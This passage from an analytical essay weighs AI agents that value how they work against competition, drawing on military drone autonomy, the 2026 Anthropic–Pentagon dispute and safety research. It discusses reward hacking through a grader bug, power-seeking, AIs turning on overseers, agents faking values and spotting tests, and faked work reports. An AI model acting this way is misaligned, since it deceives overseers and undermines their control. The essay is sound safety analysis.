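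President Trump ordered a revision on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, and required annual reviews after that. No new version appears to have come out by early December, so the 2023 text still seems to apply. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets the memorandum as a shift in priority from caution to speed. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September and complained that war was changing faster than "the process to support it".

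Some senators want to keep the human step. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Senate Armed Services Committee put the phrase about human judgement into its draft defence bill for 2027, which would turn a department policy into law. Bill text from the Office of Senator Coons (2026) calls for the department to use autonomy as much as practicable while keeping human oversight "continuous and rigorous". These aims conflict wherever the enemy can cut the communications link.

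### Jamming and autonomy in Ukraine

Drones now fly about 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from CSIS, a Washington research institute. Most depend on a continuous link to a pilot. Jamming, hills or distance can break that link, and the drone then crashes or drifts off course. One strike by a small drone takes three to six people, including a pilot, an engineer who prepares the explosive and a commander who decides whether to attack.

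Estimates of how often these drones succeed vary widely. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research body, reported in February 2025 that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's small piloted drones failed to reach their targets, depending on the part of the front and the pilot's skill. In March 2025 Kateryna Bondar, who also co-wrote *Defining Autonomy*, put the success rate at 10 to 20 per cent for drones flown by hand and 70 to 80 per cent for those with autonomous navigation.

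By Bondar's figures, an army needs five to ten manually piloted drones for each success, but fewer than two with autonomous navigation. By Watling and Reynolds's figures, it needs only two and a half to five piloted drones, which would make the gain much smaller. The two reports may not count success in the same way, and neither compared the same crews attacking similar targets under the same jamming. Developers who sell guidance systems also have a reason to quote their best results.

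Even a large gain would not show that removing human judgement helps, because a pilot commonly chooses the target before software takes over steering for the last few hundred metres, where jamming is often worst. Both armies also fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot affect. The cable adds weight and can snag, but it leaves the pilot in control until impact.

The CSIS paper is less clear about fully autonomous weapons. It first says that no one has fielded true end-to-end autonomy, with Russia's V2U drone coming closest, but later says that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. The war has clearly rewarded drones that keep working after they lose their link, but it is still uncertain whether it rewards drones that choose their own targets.

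### Anthropic and the Department of War

In 2026 the U.S. Department of Defense openly rejected a limit on an AI system, and the resulting lawsuits put much of the correspondence on record. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. That autumn the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses".

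Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept two. It prohibited lethal autonomous warfare because it thought Claude could not yet do this reliably. It also prohibited mass surveillance of Americans because it thought existing law had not anticipated what AI makes possible. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth called these concerns understandable, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and said that many other vendors had never raised them.

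Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that might endanger military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On the 27th, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving those that needed to phase it out up to six months. Hegseth then declared that no military contractor could do business with the company. On 3 March he made the formal designation under two separate laws.

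OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon on 27 February. The published contract language allowed all lawful purposes, and barred the AI from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law or department policy required human control. That limit relies on Directive 3000.09, which bans no type of autonomous weapon. Dario Amodei told Anthropic's staff that the safeguards were "safety theater". Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that by 1 May the department had also agreed to use xAI, Google and six other companies on classified systems. These companies presumably accepted an "any lawful use" clause, since Hegseth had ordered in January that every contract for AI services include one.

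The courts have split over the designation. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it, and struck down the designation under the first law. It also noted that the department is free to choose its own AI vendor. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law by two to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority required only that Hegseth had reasonable grounds to fear Claude might refuse to work during an operation, not that Anthropic intended any harm. The dissenting judge thought the law required malice.

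The majority's evidence included Claude's refusals to answer researchers at one agency. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California had found that these refusals came from the ordinary commercial version of Claude and that Anthropic promptly worked to fix the problem. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals judges had refused in April to suspend the designation, weighing one company's financial losses against the danger of judges managing military AI supplies during a conflict.

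On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the court to agree to rehear it, because it has overturned similar rulings before (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The court does not seem to have decided by early December. For now, the department can keep Claude out of its systems, and contractors that rely on Claude for government work face legal risk, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns.

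The two sides still describe the dispute differently. Emil Michael, the department's research chief, told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic refused battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His account goes beyond the two limits in the California ruling.

### When one buyer does the selecting

In a market with many buyers, a less productive agent loses ground gradually, but Anthropic lost the whole American government as a customer in one afternoon. The department wanted a supplier with no say over lawful uses and, according to the California court's findings, also wanted to make an example of a critic. The loss did not reflect how well Claude worked, since Hegseth had praised it three days earlier and Michael was still trying to agree a contract on 4 March.

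A large buyer can therefore remove a trait that barely reduces the output it gets. This is easier when the buyer has other suppliers, as Hegseth pointed out. If every leading developer had insisted on the same two limits, the department would have had to accept them, force a company to comply or build its own models. Because other developers were willing to sell, Anthropic's refusal had little effect on the department but did significant harm to Anthropic.

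This buyer is also a government, so it could try to stop other companies from dealing with Anthropic. Hegseth's ban would have ended even those contractors' dealings with Anthropic that had nothing to do with defence, but the California court blocked it. Anthropic estimates its lost business in billions of dollars, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, though no court has confirmed the sum. Harris and Cho found that contractors became wary but public use of Claude surged. Anthropic listed its shares in November. Its other customers kept it in business and allowed it to keep its limits, as Becker's analysis of customers' tastes would suggest. A supplier that sold only to armed forces would have had to drop its limits or close.

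### Japan and the gun

Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) describes the best-known case of an army turning away from a superior weapon. Portuguese travellers brought firearms to Japan in 1543, and Japanese smiths were soon making them in large numbers. Perrin thought that by the end of the century Japan probably had more guns than any other country. The Tokugawa shoguns, who took power in the early 1600s, brought gunmaking under central control and ordered fewer and fewer guns. The sword was again the samurai's chief weapon for more than two centuries.

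Some of Perrin's reasons concern the way of fighting itself. Japan had a far larger warrior class than European countries did, and many samurai resented a weapon that let a farmer with little training kill a master swordsman. They also admired the graceful movements of swordsmanship, which shooting did not require. If he is right, an armed elite valued a difficult skill for its own sake, and its preference prevailed.

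Historians have corrected much of this story. Perrin taught English literature and was not a specialist in Japan. Firearms never disappeared, and both sides used them in the Shimabara rebellion of 1637–38. Domains kept guns in their armouries, and samurai went on training in gunnery schools. David Howell's *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009) describes how widely farmers used guns to protect their crops from wild animals. Japan mostly stopped improving its guns because it had almost nobody to fight after 1638.

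The Tokugawa government had ended the civil wars, and it tightly restricted foreign contact. Within Japan it acted much like Bostrom's singleton, while the sea helped protect it from foreign rivals, and no neighbour tried to invade. These conditions ended when American warships arrived in 1853. Japanese domains bought modern rifles and fought one another with them in the 1860s. By the end of the next decade Japan had a general staff on the Prussian model, so Waltz could count it among the imitators.

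### Slow steps that help an army

Armies also keep slow procedures, even when fighting an enemy, because mistakes can be deadly. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British aircraft and an American one, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the batteries had operated largely automatically and that their crews had learned to trust the software. It recommended giving operators more control.

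The value of a human check on an air-defense battery depends on how many enemy missiles the battery faces. Suppose a battery on automatic would shoot down five friendly aircraft during a campaign. A human check would save four of them, but the delay would let through one in ten of the enemy missiles that the battery would otherwise have stopped. If there are 10 such missiles, the check saves four aircraft and lets in one missile. If there are 100, it still saves four aircraft but lets in 10 missiles, and a commander who counted a missile let in as equal to an aircraft lost would switch the check off.

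The Pentagon has kept a similar step in its software work. Its rules for AI-assisted development, which took effect on 8 September 2026 during the push for speed, require a person to review and approve any change an AI makes to safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. An outcome-driven force would also adopt this rule if faulty code did enough harm, and would drop it once AI reviewers made fewer mistakes than people.

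### What carries over to effort and learning

The fighting in Ukraine favours drones that can act quickly and without a link to an operator, regardless of what their software values. An agent that loved learning could study the enemy's jamming between missions and take the fastest route during them. It would then be at no disadvantage in combat, and its studies might be useful, as the Prussian staff's were. An agent that insisted on working out its own route under fire would be at a disadvantage because it would act more slowly than its opponent.

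The dispute over Claude was about which uses were permitted. A path-valuing agent could accept every lawful mission and differ from its rivals only in how it carried them out. But its preference for difficult routes would be part of the model, whereas Anthropic's limits were contract terms that the company had no technical means of enforcing. A military buyer could therefore find the preference harder to accept. The June memorandum calls for systems whose internal behaviour people can shape towards given objectives, and the appeals court allowed the department to exclude a model over fears that it might not cooperate, even though nobody had meant harm. An agent that sometimes ignored an order to take the shortcut would face the same objection. An agent that always obeyed such orders could take difficult routes only when its commanders had time to spare.

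If Perrin described their motives correctly, his samurai are the closest match to an agent that values the path itself. Their swordsmanship outlasted the peace that had protected it. After Japan's army carried rifles, people kept practising it as a sport and a discipline, now called kendo.

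## Whether safety could rest on agents that value process

The best reason to accept the inefficiency of agents that value process would be that they are safer. Suppose a company grades the scheduling agent with a program whose bug lets any schedule pass. An outcome-driven agent that wants a pass has a reason to exploit the bug, but an agent that wants to have worked out a good schedule does not. The second agent would also gain nothing from stealing another agent's answer or deceiving the person who marks its work.

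People extend this hope from cheating to power. Many AI researchers worry about *instrumental convergence*, the idea that agents with very different goals will want the same means, such as money, computing power and the freedom to keep running. An agent that wants to earn its results might care less about such means. The Gradient's *After Orthogonality* develops this idea at length under the formula "promote x x-ingly", which *Some Thoughts on Virtue Ethics for AIs* also uses. For example, someone who wants to be a great actor could first become President and then attract the best directors. She could also start in a regional theatre and act well, which would help her meet better directors and learn from them. In pursuits like this, doing the activity well now is a good way to do it better later, so people who love it need power less.

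The essay also proposes a decision rule. The agent scores an action by how well the action itself shows the valued quality, up to a limit, and adds how much of that quality it expects in its later actions, up to a lower limit. If the limits are 10 and 4, honest research that scores 9 now and 1 for the future totals 10. Fraud that scores 2 now can total at most 6, even if the proceeds would pay for a thousand years of honest research. A small compromise that scores 8 now and 3 for the future totals 11, so the agent would accept it.

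The scheduling agent described earlier has no such limit on how much results can count. With a weight of 20, it abandons the valued route as soon as a shortcut brings more than 20 extra units. A small weight keeps it competitive, but also means that a large enough gain will make it take the shortcut. Valuing process can restrain an agent offered an enormous gain only if the agent limits how much results can count.

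Most of the shortcuts that an agent valuing process refuses are harmless, such as copying a published method, which deceives nobody. The safety would come from refusing a few dangerous shortcuts, while most of the lost efficiency comes from refusing the many harmless ones.

### Whether such agents would seek power

People have argued online about whether an AI driven by virtues would seek power as other agents do. One imagines an AI that tries to be a good friend and occasionally organises a birthday party. It plans the party by predicting consequences, but nothing about being a good friend requires it to take over the world. Others reply that power helps with nearly everything, so an AI devoted to equality might seize control to enforce it. One adds that an agent has little use for power in a small, bounded task, but that people will also want AIs to do very hard tasks, such as stopping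 other AIs from taking over.

Much of the disagreement is about whether the agent cares about acting well now or about how much it will be able to do later. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), uses lying to explain the difference. An agent with a rule against lying refuses to tell a lie now, even if refusing will lead it to tell five later. An agent that wanted to tell as few lies as possible over its lifetime would tell the one lie to avoid the five.

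Being able to wait helps a path-valuing agent survive competition but also makes it less safe. The hobbyist can wait, so it gathers resources just as its rivals do and has much the same reasons to seek power. The cabinetmaker cares about the chair it is making today, so it has less use for power but loses customers to cheaper rivals.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) examines instrumental convergence mathematically and finds some truth in it. However, we cannot always rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its goals, so the idea may not predict much. It predicts more for an agent with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. Valuing process is therefore more likely to restrain an agent with limited power than one that could take over.

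Carlsmith says an AI's choice about whether to turn against its overseers depends on how satisfied it is with its best permitted option, how much it dislikes the forbidden methods, how much it fears failing, and how much it wants the power it would gain. A love of process could help with the first two, because the agent enjoys its ordinary work and dislikes unearned success. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI with a complicated mix of preferences will probably have at least one that nothing can fully satisfy, so it will always want more resources. Carlsmith replies that one such preference need not outweigh everything else unless the AI could take over with almost no effort or risk. He thinks people can often keep takeover from being that easy by restricting what the AI can do, at least for AIs of intermediate ability.

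### What a love of process leaves out

Even an agent with no rivals needs resources for its projects. An essay in The Gradient discusses which actions count as doing mathematics. A human mathematician picks up a pen, takes a bus to the office and perhaps buys amphetamines. An AI mathematician might open a programming tool, search for new papers, or harvest the Earth for computing power. The essay suggests that mathematics has natural boundaries that would exclude harvesting the Earth, but calls the question difficult.

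The essay's answer is to treat gathering resources as a craft with its own standards, just as a good couples' therapist has standards separate from the couple's relationship. It then gives an example that this does not solve, in which a therapist AI on Mars serves its couple devotedly but strips the Earth for computing power to serve them better. The essay therefore proposes that virtues such as kindness and honesty should govern everything an agent does. This seems right, but it means that much of the safety comes from how the agent treats people, and an agent could treat people well without caring whether its work was difficult.

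Valuing discovery gives an agent no reason to keep people alive either. In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, Yudkowsky and Soares criticise xAI's stated plan to make its AI care about truth and curiosity, in the hope that it would keep humans because they are interesting. They compare this to hoping that an AI that loved symmetry would spare us because our bodies are symmetrical, when it could arrange the same atoms more symmetrically. Even if it needed humans, it might breed the most symmetrical ones and store them using few resources, much as farmers bred chickens to lay faster and kept them in miserable conditions.

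The same problem arises for an agent that enjoys competition. Suits's Jones needs Robinson to race against, but an AI could race a copy of itself and get a closer match. The argument shows that curiosity would not protect us from an AI powerful enough to replace whatever people provide. It does not show that a weaker curious agent would harm anyone.

An agent may also dislike most of the work its projects require. A system that loves proving theorems might hire outcome-driven agents to raise money and buy computing time, and one of them might deceive a supplier to get a better price. If the system does only a tenth of the work itself, its love of proof guides only that tenth. The Gradient compares such helpers to a secret police force that a government sets up to protect democracy. If the government pays the police more whenever they report an enemy, they may distort the policy they were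 supposed to serve.

The essay's remedy is for the agent to judge its helpers, and any helpers they use, by the standard it applies to itself. That works only if the standard covers raising money as well as proving theorems. Competition also encourages delegation. An agent whose preferred process makes it 10 per cent less efficient could cut that loss to 1 per cent by handing nine-tenths of its work to helpers without such a preference. It would then be more competitive, but its values would guide less of the work.

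A participant in the online debate also objects that if developers knew how to make an outcome-driven helper reliably serve a virtuous agent, they could probably use the same technique to make it serve people directly. They would already have solved the harder problem of making the helper reliable, though the virtuous agent might still be useful as a supervisor because it could watch far more helpers than people could.

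### How much depends on what rivals do

Whether safety could rest on agents that value process, despite competition, depends on how people use them. People might rely on them as the only safeguard for the whole world, as a safeguard within one deployment, or as a stopgap for a few years while researchers develop something better.

Suppose 100 organisations run powerful agents, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance a year of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is 63.4 per cent. If one organisation switches to agents that would never cause one, that chance falls only to 63 per cent. If 90 switch, it is still nearly 10 per cent. Path-valuing agents that survive in a niche can therefore protect the people who use them while barely reducing the risk to the world.

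Agents that value process could protect the world by themselves only if they replaced nearly every other powerful agent. Every organisation would have to accept less efficient agents, including those with the most to gain by refusing. In *Aligning to Virtues* (2026), the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposes training AIs to have virtues such as integrity and kindness, partly because he thinks virtues help many agents to cooperate. One commenter replies that an AI committed to playing fair is at a disadvantage against one that will do whatever works. Another asks how virtuous agents could withstand defectors, and suggests that somebody would have to verify an AI's honesty by examining its internal workings.

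Agents that value process could instead police the others, but they would need more resources just to match the others' output. They would also have to hold great power, even though the hope was that they would have little use for it. A singleton, Bostrom's term for a single agency that makes the world's highest-level decisions, could impose such values everywhere, but the world's safety would then depend on the singleton.

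Safety in a single deployment requires much less of the agent. Carlsmith argues that an AI has to behave safely only in the situations it meets in use, not in every imaginable one. Suppose a hospital's agents do work worth £1 million a year, and a falsified safety record would cost the hospital £10 million. If agents that value process cut the yearly chance of a falsified record from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent, they save £150,000 a year on average. The hospital could then accept losing up to 15 per cent of the value of the agents' work to inefficient routes.

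Only the hospital has to accept that cost, and ruthless agents at other hospitals do not make its own agents falsify records. The safer agents can therefore protect the hospital even with a small share of the market, provided that somebody still makes them and rivals don't drive the hospital out of business. If the harm would fall mainly on outsiders, the hospital might spend too little on preventing it, and a regulator would have to require the safer agents.

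A developer could use path-valuing agents for a limited period to research how to make later AIs safe. Carlsmith has some hope for AIs of intermediate ability in this role, but thinks that relying on the strange motives of smarter-than-human AIs would be extremely dangerous, and wants people to move quickly to something better. If output determines the speed of research, agents whose inefficient routes reduce output by 10 per cent would take ten months to do nine months of work. A developer with a lead of several months could accept that delay. By the earlier growth formula, a growth gap of 5 percentage points a year would lower these agents' share from 50 to 47.5 per cent in two years, while a gap of 100 points would lower it to 12 per cent. Slow selection therefore leaves time to use these agents, unless a rival builds something dangerous before the research is finished.

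Safety research might also benefit from AIs that value understanding. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), the researcher Steven Byrnes considers a future AI that works like the human brain. If it only wanted to please people with its safety plan, it would try to convince them, and people often believe plans that are wrong. He would prefer an AI that hates being confused, enjoys working things out, and takes pride in honestly sharing what it finds. He admits that the mechanism he has in mind looks convoluted and isn't sure it would remain stable in a powerful AI.

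| Use | Process cost it could bear | Who must accept the cost | Whether rivals without the value defeat the purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only safeguard for the world | Almost none, unless everybody bears it | Nearly every organisation with powerful agents | Yes, and a few are enough |
| Safeguard for one deployment | Up to the value of the harm it prevents | The owner, perhaps under a regulator's orders | Only if they drive the owner out of business or attack its agents |
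| Help for a limited period | As much as the developer's lead allows | The leading developers | Only if they catch up too soon |

### When the display is cheaper than the value

Buyers and regulators who want such agents can only choose those that seem to have the right values. Byrnes thinks an AI learns to seem honest more easily than it learns to be honest, because people's immediate reactions depend on the impression it makes. Similarly, an agent could copy the published schedule and then write a convincing account of false starts that never happened.

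Suppose an efficient agent earns 100, and buyers will pay 15 more for an agent that seems to care how it works. An agent that really does care loses 10 by working less efficiently, so it earns 105. An imitator spends 1 on appearing to care and earns 114. Imitators therefore grow faster than genuine agents and replace them, even though buyers are rewarding the value they want. If being caught costs an imitator 60, buyers would have to catch imitators more than 15 per cent of the time for genuine agents to earn more.

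Training that rewards an agent for appearing to value process will strengthen that appearance like any other behaviour, so an imitator need not be plotting anything. A genuine value can also go wrong when an agent takes it too far. A commenter on Ngo's post gives the examples of extreme ascetics and courage that turned into recklessness. He adds that an agent committed to honour could decide that an opponent had broken his word and that it was therefore just to attack him.

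An imitator may do no harm while people can see everything it does, but it becomes dangerous when it can be sure that nobody will catch it. Byrnes wonders whether his own honesty depends on the chance of exposure, because when he is tempted to lie he pictures someone finding out. But he also worries about lies that the other person wouldn't mind, and he readily annoys people by disagreeing in public when he is confident he is right. He concludes that he is mostly protecting his pride in being honest and correct. He thinks such motives could survive even when one side has overwhelming power, but only if the AI develops them in the right way.

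Ngo concedes that virtues give an AI more room to use its own judgement, which makes it harder to tell whether training has worked. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith identifies a more general obstacle. Developers cannot safely and directly test whether an AI will reject a chance to escape their control, because a real test would have to give it that chance.

Testers can offer an agent harmless imitations of dangerous shortcuts. If it refuses them in 300 independent tests, testers can be 95 per cent confident that it would take such a shortcut less than about 1 per cent of the time, provided it behaves the same way outside the tests. An agent that only pretends to value process will pass all 300 if it recognises that it is being tested.

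Better evidence would come from real, low-stakes jobs where the agent has good reason to think nobody will check how it worked. Researchers would secretly record its computing time and compare this with its account of its efforts. An agent that really valued the process would keep taking the inefficient route, while an imitator would take the shortcut and describe work it had not done. Researchers could also look for the internal activity that predicts a refusal, suppress it, and see whether the agent starts to cheat while still describing itself as careful. They would have to examine its helpers too. Good results would justify trusting the agent with similar jobs, but would be much weaker evidence of what it would do with power it had never had.

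### Comparing process values with other safeguards

Supporters can reply that every safety measure reduces output. OpenAI's monitoring, for instance, reduced the output of the work it covered by a larger share than the scheduling agent loses by valuing process. A fair comparison with the alternatives therefore covers how much output each measure loses, how much risk it removes and how long it lasts.

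Suppose a company's agents attempt 100 harmful shortcuts a year and its monitors stop 90 of them. If valuing process makes the agents attempt half as many, and the monitors still stop 90%, the number that succeed falls from 10 to 5. If the monitors stopped 99%, halving the attempts would prevent only one success every two years. Such values therefore help most where monitoring is weak, for example in work too complicated for people to follow, but that is also where an agent can most easily fake them.

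Other aims for training have their own drawbacks. Ngo argues that AIs built to pursue good outcomes have a reason to acquire power, which brings them into conflict with people who disagree with or distrust them. He thinks fixed rules are too rigid, since an AI could obey a rule against lying and still mislead people. An obedient AI will do terrible things for whoever controls it. An agent that cares about doing its work honestly might refuse to falsify a report even when its owner asks it to.

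The strongest alternative is probably an agent that cares how it does things only where a shortcut would be dangerous. It would refuse to deceive people or seize control, but would copy a published schedule. This agent would still be at a disadvantage wherever deception helps, though not on honest work, and Carlsmith points out that the size of the disadvantage affects how strongly selection acts against a motive. A general preference for difficult routes would add to the disadvantage, so it would be justified only if it made the agent refuse dangerous shortcuts more reliably.

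Ngo gives a reason to think safety could rest on agents that value process. He says that people committed to honesty find it harder to talk themselves into a white lie than people who weigh the consequences each time, and he expects virtuous AIs to keep their values better when people try to train them to cause harm. A commenter expects the opposite, arguing that reinforcement learning gradually removes any inclination to resist temptation. Developers could test this by training two equally able agents to refuse dangerous shortcuts, training one of them to love difficult work as well, and then retraining both for speed. If both still refused equally often, the love of difficult work would have made that agent less efficient without making it safer.

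Monitoring is easier to restore after a period of neglect than a value that agents have lost. A company can resume monitoring when it sees trouble, but it may not notice that the value is gone, and would have to train it in again.
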